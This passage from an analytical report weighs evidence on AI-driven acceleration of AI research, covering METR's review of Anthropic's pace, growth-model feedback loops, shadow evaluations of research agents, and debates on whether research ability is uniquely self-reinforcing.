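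Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration with the release of Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's number is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only the released models could still attribute the change to a single jump with Mythos, but that the internal models make this explanation untenable. But the case for a lasting change in the trend then depends on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

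METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this would mean that it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. Fully autonomous contributions were less important, although METR saw some signs that they would soon matter more.

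The acceleration was larger than some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median forecaster 8 per cent.

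METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The finding also concerns a company that can keep buying chips, so it can't show that experimental compute would be no obstacle with a fixed stock of chips, as premise 3 requires for a software explosion.

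### What the public can check

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, and said the information could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to say whether its conclusions depended on the removed information, and they did depend on it.

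Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks.

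Readers of the public version therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, especially for the 80 per cent and the finding on bottlenecks. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though the companies give it access to their models. The missing evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

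Anthropic and METR disagreed earlier over how to interpret the speed-up from AI. Anthropic's public risk report of August described it as considerable but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR read a private version in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The dispute had practical consequences because METR considered it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning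 threshold.

### What doubled, and compared with what

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, such as programming problems with a known solution. METR warns that it might therefore overstate the real improvement. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so models may improve faster on them than on work whose quality is hard to judge quickly.

Part of the acceleration may also be a return to normal, since METR says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. This is hard to judge from industry-wide data. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability and found that three of them, including the ECI, had already sped up relative to a straight trend from 2023. Two straight lines, the later one steeper, fitted these measures best.

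Epoch AI's result also suggests that a new kind of model can make the trend steeper without AI doing any of the research that produced it. The earlier acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises another possibility, that a jump in benchmark results may reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that companies can't sustain. METR's access helps it assess this possibility, and it is confident that the acceleration at Anthropic didn't come from a faster expansion of training compute.

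If total progress did become 1.9 times as fast, progress in software (algorithms and data) would have become about three times as fast. This assumes that software supplied about two fifths of earlier progress, as the industry's growth rates suggest, and that training compute kept growing at its old rate. The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the index, but it suggests that a doubling in the rate of overall progress may reflect a larger change in research.

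### The compute that did grow

Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out other kinds of compute. In a reply to METR published on 28 November, Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute. Faster researchers produce more ideas to test, and many of them would have to wait without more compute for experiments.

Greenblatt's equation makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which treats labour and compute as partial substitutes (elasticity σ = 1). If research compute stays fixed, AI has to make labour about 3.5 times as productive for software progress to double. If the company expands that compute in step with labour, each only has to double, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain, measured in logarithms, and compute for 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's estimate would reduce AI's share of the acceleration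 from 80 per cent to 44. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half, and says that the result doesn't depend on this particular equation.

The argument relies on Anthropic's incentive to buy compute, which doesn't show how much the company bought. METR, which saw far more of the company's data, still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The argument and METR's assessment may also address different questions. If better AI led Anthropic to run more experiments, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain, including the part that needed extra chips.

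To judge whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, though, the extra chips have to be counted as an outside input, and both labour and chips changed at every leading company. Inference compute raises the same problem, because AI agents do research only while they are running. Part of what looks like the effect of better models may come from running many more of them.

The share of OpenAI's research compute used by coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months, which shows how large that effect could be. The share must have been at most 1 per cent at the start, since it can't exceed 100 per cent, and for the same reason it can't keep growing at that rate for long. A company can speed up its research by moving chips from other uses to agents, but once agents use a large part of the total, further growth requires more chips. Tadepalli thinks the role of compute favours regulations that restrict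 compute for research. Such a rule would limit an input to AI research without limiting the models' research ability.

### Faster progress without an explosion

A doubled pace might not last, because the extra speed from a single increase in research effort fades as ideas get harder to find.

The pace of software progress could also settle at a higher level. Suppose that staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate and that the loop has a constant strength s below 1. In the simple model, software eventually improves 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast as it would without the loop. A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, and a strength of 0.56, the value from the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, raises it 2.3-fold. Even if software at Anthropic now improves three times as fast as before and AI caused all of the change, a strength of 0.67 would be enough to explain it. With such a loop, progress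 would slow down if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

METR's measurement fits a self-sustaining acceleration as well, because a loop that had recently passed a strength of 1 would also begin with a modest increase in pace. But the measurement makes it hard to believe that the loop is negligible. The loop's strength probably isn't constant, since AI's contribution to research seems to grow with each model. As the strength approaches 1, small increases have large effects on the long-run pace. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 would double the pace again, and going from 0.75 to 0.9 would multiply it by another 2.5. Neither increase would make the acceleration self-sustaining.

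More benchmark scores alone won't be enough to tell these possibilities apart for some time. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and inference for research, and how quickly each expense is growing. Outsiders could then subtract the contribution of extra staff and chips and see how much acceleration remained.

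## Whether gains in AI research carry over to other abilities

The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a known solution. Premise 4 of the argument is that the gains from automated research carry over to dangerous abilities, but many of those abilities are very different from solving programming problems. If they improve much more slowly, a company's progress on algorithms could accelerate with little effect on the outside world.

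### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues account for whether gains in AI research carry over to other abilities by splitting capability in their growth model into a narrow kind, which improves algorithms, and a broad kind, which raises economic output. One could treat military abilities the same way as broad ones.

As in their simpler model, algorithmic progress accelerates if the elasticities of the feedback routes add up to more than 1. That sum, S, is now:

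S = (1 − β) + n × k

Here k is the percentage by which narrow capability rises when A rises by 1 per cent, and n is the percentage by which algorithms improve faster when narrow capability rises by 1 per cent. Broad capability doesn't appear in the formula, because it adds nothing to research effort. For broad capability to accelerate too, the condition is:

S + q > 1

Suppose a 1 per cent rise in A raises broad capability by e per cent, and q is the percentage change in e for each 1 per cent rise in A. If e stays constant, q is zero and progress in broad capability accelerates whenever algorithmic progress does. If e shrinks as algorithms improve, q is negative and progress in broad capability may slow down while algorithmic progress speeds up.

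An acceleration therefore stays narrow only if efficiency's effect on broad capability keeps weakening, so a small e is not enough. If that effect were always a tenth of the effect on narrow capability, broad capability would grow more slowly but would still accelerate.

For example, let S be 1.2 and q be −0.3. After ten doublings of efficiency, algorithms improve four times as fast as at the start, but each percentage gain in efficiency raises broad capability only an eighth as much, so broad capability grows half as fast as it did at first. If broad capability initially rose in proportion to efficiency, it would be about 18 times its starting level by then, and it could never exceed 28 times that level however good the algorithms became.

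Nobody has measured q for broad capability. Cunningham and colleagues guess that the corresponding term for capability as a whole is close to zero, because ECI scores have risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. But ECI scores are weak evidence about abilities that benchmarks miss. The guess also depends on better algorithms having the same effect as more compute.

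They still consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Ordinary scaling might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Practical abilities, by contrast, are held back by a shortage of data. They concede that their clean split is a strong simplification. The abilities that accelerate would probably include much of mathematics and software development, because their results are easy to check. There might then be new materials from computational chemistry and solutions to old mathematical puzzles, but slow progress in messier fields.

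### Growth spurts

An acceleration could also be narrow in another sense, if AI improves some of the algorithms that go into a model and not others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute costs add:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI helps improve only the second. The table assumes that each process accounts for half the cost at the start.

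| Second process becomes cheaper by | Total cost, compared with the start | Overall gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 75% | 1.33-fold |
| 10-fold | 55% | 1.82-fold |
| 100-fold | 50.5% | 1.98-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 50.05% | 2.00-fold |

Once the second process is 100 times cheaper, it accounts for only 1 per cent of the total cost, and halving its cost again cuts the total by half a per cent. If both processes had become just ten times cheaper, the total cost would have fallen tenfold. Progress on the easier process can look explosive for a while, but the loop weakens as that process becomes a smaller part of the cost. The growth spurt ends unless AI starts to improve the first process too.

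A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. For instance, if the programs that control a chip's calculations already use half of the chip's theoretical capacity, further work on them can at most double their speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, such as in running a trained model at lower cost, and less with designing new architectures. This makes a narrow spurt of progress more likely. Automated researchers might be very good at raising benchmark scores but still fail to find methods that let a model learn quickly in an unfamiliar setting. However, a system optimizing only for higher scores might discover such a method by chance, and progress could then broaden very quickly.

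### Shadow evaluations

AI research itself provides some evidence on how far abilities carry over, because it includes both tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the second kind with a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. An agent worked on each question without seeing the original paper and wrote its own, which one of the original researchers then graded as a conference reviewer would.

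One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which the researchers granted because the agents had handed in drafts that the agents themselves had rated below the standard for acceptance.

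The human authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Their early ideas were also reasonable and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

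The agents misjudged what their results meant and what to do next. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. One of the human authors called this a "proof by example". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

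The study is very small. It covers two questions in five runs, including two early trials and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions by their own methods. The lead researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence.

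They think more time wouldn't have changed the results. This is convincing for the two main runs, because the agents left so much unused, but less so for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used its whole budget in just over two days and had little left when it began to test its best idea at a larger scale. The results also describe only the models of mid-2026, whose great skill at checkable work had not yet carried over to open-ended work in the same field. They can't show how long that gap will last.

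The AI reviews suggest one way the gap might close. If AI can reliably recognise bad research, open-ended research would become easier to check, and companies could train agents on the AI's verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether this would work, because both papers the AI reviewed deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

### The comparison with mathematics

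In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI companies may not need much open-ended research. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by autumn 2026 AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Patel accepts Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics, but replies that AI solved a famous problem without being able to do either.

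Patel thinks this limitation matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of proofs. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and it can find out by trying it. He recounts a researcher's argument that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because its main component was already familiar. On this view, persistence and wide knowledge of existing ideas could produce even rare breakthroughs.

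In a passage quoted in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, Patel says that AI has overtaken the best people within a few years wherever it could check its answers and practise thousands of times, and that AI research has "those same verifiable properties". He expects automated research to lead to systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, so his argument needs premise 4 as well as premise 2.

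Cindy Wu objected that before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to define a score worth improving, which she thinks is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures of general progress already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods developed for one purpose have often worked for others. Researchers designed the Transformer for translation, but it is also good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and these models are now useful in many fields.

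Patel also describes a study he commissioned that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Ho and Whitfill had said that such a result would make them think a software explosion less likely. Patel draws the opposite lesson, because the data improved mainly through better methods of filtering and of generating artificial text, which machine learning researchers can develop without expertise in any other subject. But his evidence comes from public pretraining datasets, and practical skills may depend more on later phases of training.

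Companies have often had to train office skills one at a time. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel himself described a supply chain of firms that build practice tasks to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. If skill in mathematics and programming carried over easily to office work, companies would have less reason to pay for these tasks. Patel still says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. He believes that a year of automated research could bring as much progress as the period from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and that this would make the next systems far more general.

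### When checking is slow

The comparison with mathematics is weakest for ideas whose value takes a long time to show, sometimes decades or much longer. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* gives an example from astronomy. Copernicus was right that the planets go round the sun, but his model had circular orbits and at first made worse predictions than the theory it replaced. An automated researcher that kept only the changes that improved its score would have rejected his model. Mathematics has similar cases. In an interview, Dwarkesh Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, discuss conceptual breakthroughs whose value took a century to become clear.

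AI companies don't have to wait a century, but their most important tests can be expensive, since some algorithms show their full advantage only in large training runs. A cheap test may also measure the wrong thing. In the shadow evaluation on tables of data, the agent could check every detector it built, but it relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data, so its results were easy to verify but didn't answer the question. This supports Wu's objection more than Patel's reply, although one experiment can't settle the matter.

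Forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to overcome these difficulties soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Both estimates combine the chance that AI research accelerates with the chance that the gains carry over to other abilities.

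### From narrow to broad

Automated research could broaden AI's abilities by finding general learning methods. The most useful methods would let a model learn from a few examples, or keep learning while people use it, because it could then pick up a new skill without a company first building thousands of practice tasks. Without such a method, each field needs its own data and some way to tell good work from bad. Research inside a data centre can supply both for programming, but it can't supply the results of a medical trial or customers' responses to a new product.

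For the economy to change, firms would also have to put the new abilities to use. Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues in his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument is a better reason to expect slow economic change than to expect safety, because a single attacker can use a dangerous ability without waiting for industries to adopt it.

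Premise 4 also doesn't require every ability to improve. Some dangerous abilities are easy to check, and finding flaws in software is the clearest case. An AI system can attack a copy of a program and see at once whether the attack works, so it can easily practise thousands of times. It uses many of the same skills to write and debug research code. Some parts of a real attack, such as staying unnoticed in an unfamiliar network, are harder to rehearse, but faster progress in checkable work would probably improve hacking almost as directly as it improved algorithms.

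Unlike hacking techniques, designs for biological weapons must be tested in a laboratory, and messages for mass persuasion must be tested on an audience. A narrow acceleration could therefore make a company's models much better at hacking within months, while their abilities in biology and persuasion improved at closer to the usual pace.

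## Whether other abilities feed back as strongly

Premise 5 is that no other ability feeds back into AI progress as strongly as AI research ability does. Testing it requires comparing the direct route, in which AI improves algorithms, with indirect routes through other technologies and money. For example, a model that drafts contracts or books travel doesn't improve algorithms, but the money it earns can pay for chips, data and experiments for the next model.

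### Research fields that help one another

The growth equation used so far describes a single field of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a network of fields. Each field has its own level of technology and diminishing returns, but progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Better technology also raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more research.

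Automation strengthens both connections. A laboratory with more money can't quickly find more good scientists, but if AI does the research, the laboratory can buy chips and run more copies of the AI. Davidson and colleagues conclude that growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns.

Progress in two fields can speed up together even if it would fade in either alone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each doubling in software quality leads to 0.6 further doublings in software and 0.5 in chip quality, and that each doubling in chip quality leads to 0.6 further doublings in chips and 0.5 in software. Progress in either field alone would fade, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both fields double, each gains 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 further doublings, and progress speeds up. The help has to run in both directions. If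 better chips helped software but better software did nothing for chips, progress in chips would fade, and progress in software would fade after it.

Growth can become explosive even when no field directly improves itself. Suppose one doubling of software led to two doublings of chips, and one doubling of chips led to 0.6 doublings of software. Each doubling of software would then lead, through chips, to another 1.2 doublings of software. With more fields, the calculation needs a matrix, a square table of each field's effect on every other. Growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how much the whole network amplifies a gain, is above 1. This eigenvalue is a property of the whole network, so it can't be credited to any one field.

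Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, growth in the model reached infinity within six years. As in the simpler growth model, the infinity isn't literal. The mix is heavily weighted towards software, which gives premise 5 some support. But the result is for both kinds of automation together, and it assumes that AI does all software research, which no company has achieved. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, a condition much like the one Tadepalli derived for capability.

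### Adding the loops together

Cunningham and colleagues use a version with three loops whose strengths can simply be added. One is the research loop, whose strength came to about 0.56 in the calibration with Anthropic's figures. Another runs through training. More capable models bring in more money, the money buys training compute and data, and these make the next models more capable even if no algorithm improves. In the third, the money buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improve the algorithms. Progress accelerates if:

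(n × k ÷ β) + (y × t) + (y × x × k ÷ β) > 1

As before, k is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and n is the response of algorithmic progress to capability. The new terms describe what money does:

- y is the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1 per cent.
- t is the percentage by which capability rises when training compute and data both rise by 1 per cent.
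- x is the percentage by which algorithms improve faster when research compute rises by 1 per cent.

The formula assumes that purchases of chips and data rise in proportion to output. The numbers in the example below are invented, and nobody has measured most of the real values.

| Loop | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.3 × 1 ÷ 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Purchased training compute and data | 0.2 × 1.25 | 0.25 |
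| Purchased research compute | 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.05 |

The total passes 1, although no loop comes close to that alone. It would be 0.45 without the research loop and 0.60 without the two economic loops. Research ability contributes the most in this example, but removing any one of the three loops would bring the total below 1 and stop the acceleration. Anyone who singled out research ability because the acceleration depends on it would have to single out the ability to earn money for the same reason.

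Diminishing returns don't affect the three loops equally. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, so that β is 0.75 instead of 0.5, the research loop falls to 0.40 and the loop through research compute to 0.13. The training loop stays at 0.25, because buying a larger training run doesn't require a new idea. The research loop is then only about 4 per cent stronger than the two economic loops combined, instead of a third stronger. Steeper diminishing returns would therefore make research ability less exceptional, as well as making an acceleration less likely.

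Both economic loops depend on y, and its value depends on whose output we consider. It currently looks small for a whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three.

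For a single AI firm, y may be much larger. Revenue at such firms has grown about threefold a year, so it would have risen about fourfold in the 15 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If better models caused all of that growth, each of the 16 ECI points between the two models raised revenue by about 9 per cent, which matches the figure for research effort in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. Multiplying this by the same 6.5 for the effect of compute on capability gives a training loop of about 0.56, as strong as the research loop.

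That is almost certainly too high. Revenue also grows because firms hire salespeople and customers learn what existing models can do. One firm can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but if every AI firm does so, the price rises and each dollar buys less. Spending also depends only loosely on earnings, because investors provide most of the money AI companies spend. Investors respond to what they expect models to do, so a convincing demonstration of research ability could raise money before any customer had paid for it. Even so, the calculation makes it hard to treat the economic loops as a minor addition to the research loop.

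### Software, chips, robots and ordinary work

Some other kinds of research may have higher returns than AI software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, compare three feedback loops: software, chip technology and the production of chips by robots. They describe the paper as a rough research note. The first three rows of the table use their estimates of r. The table also includes general economic work, for which Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of 0.32. The delays in the table are rough judgements.

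| | Returns (r) | Delay round the loop | New physical investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software research | About 1 | Weeks to months | Little, unless experiments need more chips |
| Chip design | About 4 | Years | New chips, often new production lines |
| Robotics and chip production | Above 1 | Years | Robots, factories, power, raw materials |
| General economic work | About 0.3 from ideas alone, but growth can accelerate if output is reinvested | Years to decades | Machines and buildings of every kind, and data centres |

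The r of 4 for chip design depends on several adjustments. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from an r of about 5 and reduce it to 3, assuming that human thought makes up 60 per cent of the inputs to hardware research. They double that to 6, because a company with more compute can also train a more capable model, and lower it to 4 because the easiest improvements are running out. Some experts think today's chip technology is near its limits, which would lower r further, though they expect it to stay comfortably above 1. These adjustments are no better measured than those Eth and Davidson made for software. But Bloom and colleagues' figure for chip density also implies an r of 5, so there are two reasons to think chip research has the higher returns.

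For robots, the argument is more direct. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also improve robot technology, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could work against this, but in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages. But the robots would have to be able to build chip factories without people.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that a loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. Returns from different loops add up in their model, so they put the chance at 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three. If the uncertainties were independent, the chance that at least one of software and chip technology could sustain an acceleration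 by itself would already be 82.5 per cent. Their lower figure of 75 per cent makes sense because the loops could fail for the same reason. For instance, every loop would be weaker if greater intelligence helped little with research.

On returns alone, premise 5 looks wrong. Software is the weakest of the three loops, and designing chips is a different ability from improving AI software, even if the same model can do both.

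Ordinary economic work has even produced accelerating growth before. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill note that the human population took about 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 0, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it, so food production more than doubled when the population did. Population growth has since slowed, partly because richer families have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI that does people's work could "rekindle" the acceleration.

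The case for software therefore has to rest on how quickly its feedback loop repeats. Suppose each software cycle takes three months and makes progress 20 per cent faster, while each chip cycle takes two years and makes progress 50 per cent faster. After four years, the software loop would have made progress about 18 times as fast and the chip loop only 2.25 times as fast, even though each chip cycle brings a larger gain.

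### The case for broad automation

Some economists and forecasters expect AI to transform the world but don't expect research to play a special role. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in a 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that AI will matter mainly because it does ordinary work, both before and after it becomes better than people at research.

Erdil and Barnett start with how little growth comes from research today. According to official American figures, research by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. They double this to allow for public research. Over the same period, output per unit of labour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year, so research accounts for roughly a fifth of that growth. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest from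 better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods.

A 1 per cent increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6 per cent, which Erdil and Barnett think is about five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in research. Bloom and colleagues assumed that research causes all growth in productivity beyond what extra labour and capital explain. Erdil and Barnett reject this assumption, but even under it, 1 per cent more research raises output by only 0.3 per cent. They conclude that if AI can do any job, most of the gain will come from using it throughout the economy, and the larger economy can then pay for more machines and more AI.

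Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of compute for experiments to stop a software explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, though they accept that one would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, and they calculate that a similar value in AI research would end the acceleration before efficiency had risen tenfold. They add that software libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated a good deal of research without any dramatic speed-up.

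They also doubt that AI will take over research before other work. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, including just one of the five most important. The others needed things like handling tissue samples, using instruments or directing a long study. By the time AI can do all of this, they argue, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs. They suggest the name "general automation explosion", and think ordinary abilities, such as using a web browser or office software, will probably be more important to track than performance on research tasks.

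The growth figures are good evidence about where AI's economic value will come from, but premise 5 is about which ability speeds up AI progress. Research can be a small part of the economy and still be most of what an AI company needs for a better model. The example of medical scientists doesn't carry over well either, because their work involves handling physical samples, while AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers.

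AI has changed AI research sooner than it has changed the rest of the economy, so events since 2025 have not followed the order Erdil and Barnett expected. AI already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and METR's best guess is that it caused most of the recent acceleration there, while most of the executives in the survey saw no effect on their firms. But Erdil and Barnett's prediction was about full automation, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were still failing at open-ended research in mid-2026. Erdil and Barnett could still be right that the last parts of a researcher's job will be as hard to automate as most other work.

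Tamay Besiroglu made a related argument in an interview with Patel. He compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power increased enormously, but agriculture, transport, law and finance changed at the same time, and people moved to cities. He expects smart AI systems to be one of many changes that together accelerate growth.

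The comparison is a good reason not to explain a whole transformation by one input, but it doesn't show that every input fed back equally. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled more engines, a loop that no change in contract law could create. Besiroglu's view of how AI improves is a better reason to doubt premise 5. He counted about three major new abilities in ten years: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning with code and mathematics. The compute in the largest training runs grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the same period. If each further ability takes another thousandfold increase in compute, whoever can pay for chips controls the pace. He thought that three or four more orders of magnitude would take a sizeable share of the world's output, so the economy would have to grow before AI could improve much further.

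Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, and Patel has invested in it. All three therefore have a commercial interest in broad automation, just as the AI companies have one in automated research.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objects in his newsletter Hyperdimensional to treating AI's contribution to its own development as new. He distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. Ball thinks it's easier to name technologies that work this way than ones that don't. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. As far as anyone knows, this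 has never happened. People don't meet this standard either, since they pass on knowledge to their children but don't design their children's brains.

Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. METR's finding at Anthropic was about well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually specified them, working towards goals that managers had set. He also attributes much of the change to the large increase in compute for running models, which depends on how much capital a company can raise.

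Ball has a stake in the question because he joined OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures in July 2026, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), a notice from FAI, the institute where he had worked. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that his new team would work on the company's frontier AI policy and its internal governance. He writes that the essay gives only his own views. In it, he supports legally requiring people to keep control of AI development but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI.

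Ball's examples are good evidence against the claim that a feedback loop is enough to make a technology unique. But his distinction depends on who directs the work, not on how strong the loop is. AI that needed no human help could still have an r of 0.5, so that its progress would slow down, while AI under close human direction could speed up research many times over. Ball calls weak recursion one of the most powerful forces in the history of technology, and thinks it could make AI improve faster over the coming year than ever before.

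His categories leave out another difference between AI and iron or railways. Better iron gave a smith better tools, but it never took over a growing share of the smith's work. Chan and colleagues think the software loop is unusual because AI can take over a growing share of AI research, and this reason applies long before people stop directing the research.

### Few people, little equipment, little time

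People who single out AI research often accept that other feedback loops exist but expect the software loop to come first. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation that puts this view strongly. The quoted argument is that automating AI research is "enough to kick off intense feedback loops", even if robotics takes longer and society is slow to adopt AI in medicine or law. Millions of automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems in automating everything else.

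The software loop has the advantage of involving few people. Erdil and Barnett point out that the American economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. This makes research a small market, but it also lets a company automate a large part of AI research without changing how most people work. The company doesn't have to persuade customers or obtain a professional licence, and its own staff know the job and have detailed records of past work. Researchers are also expensive, so AI that is too costly to replace an office worker may still be worth using in research. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because a company can discard 99 bad ideas and keep the good one.

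The software loop also needs less new equipment. A better algorithm runs on chips a company already has, but the economic loops need new data centres, which other people can block. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also mention that the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in AI.

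In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60 per cent chance that, once AI can do all AI research, a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress at the current pace into one. A new chip factory might still be under construction at the end of that year. But their central estimate of r, the returns to software research, is only 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and the forecast is as uncertain as that estimate.

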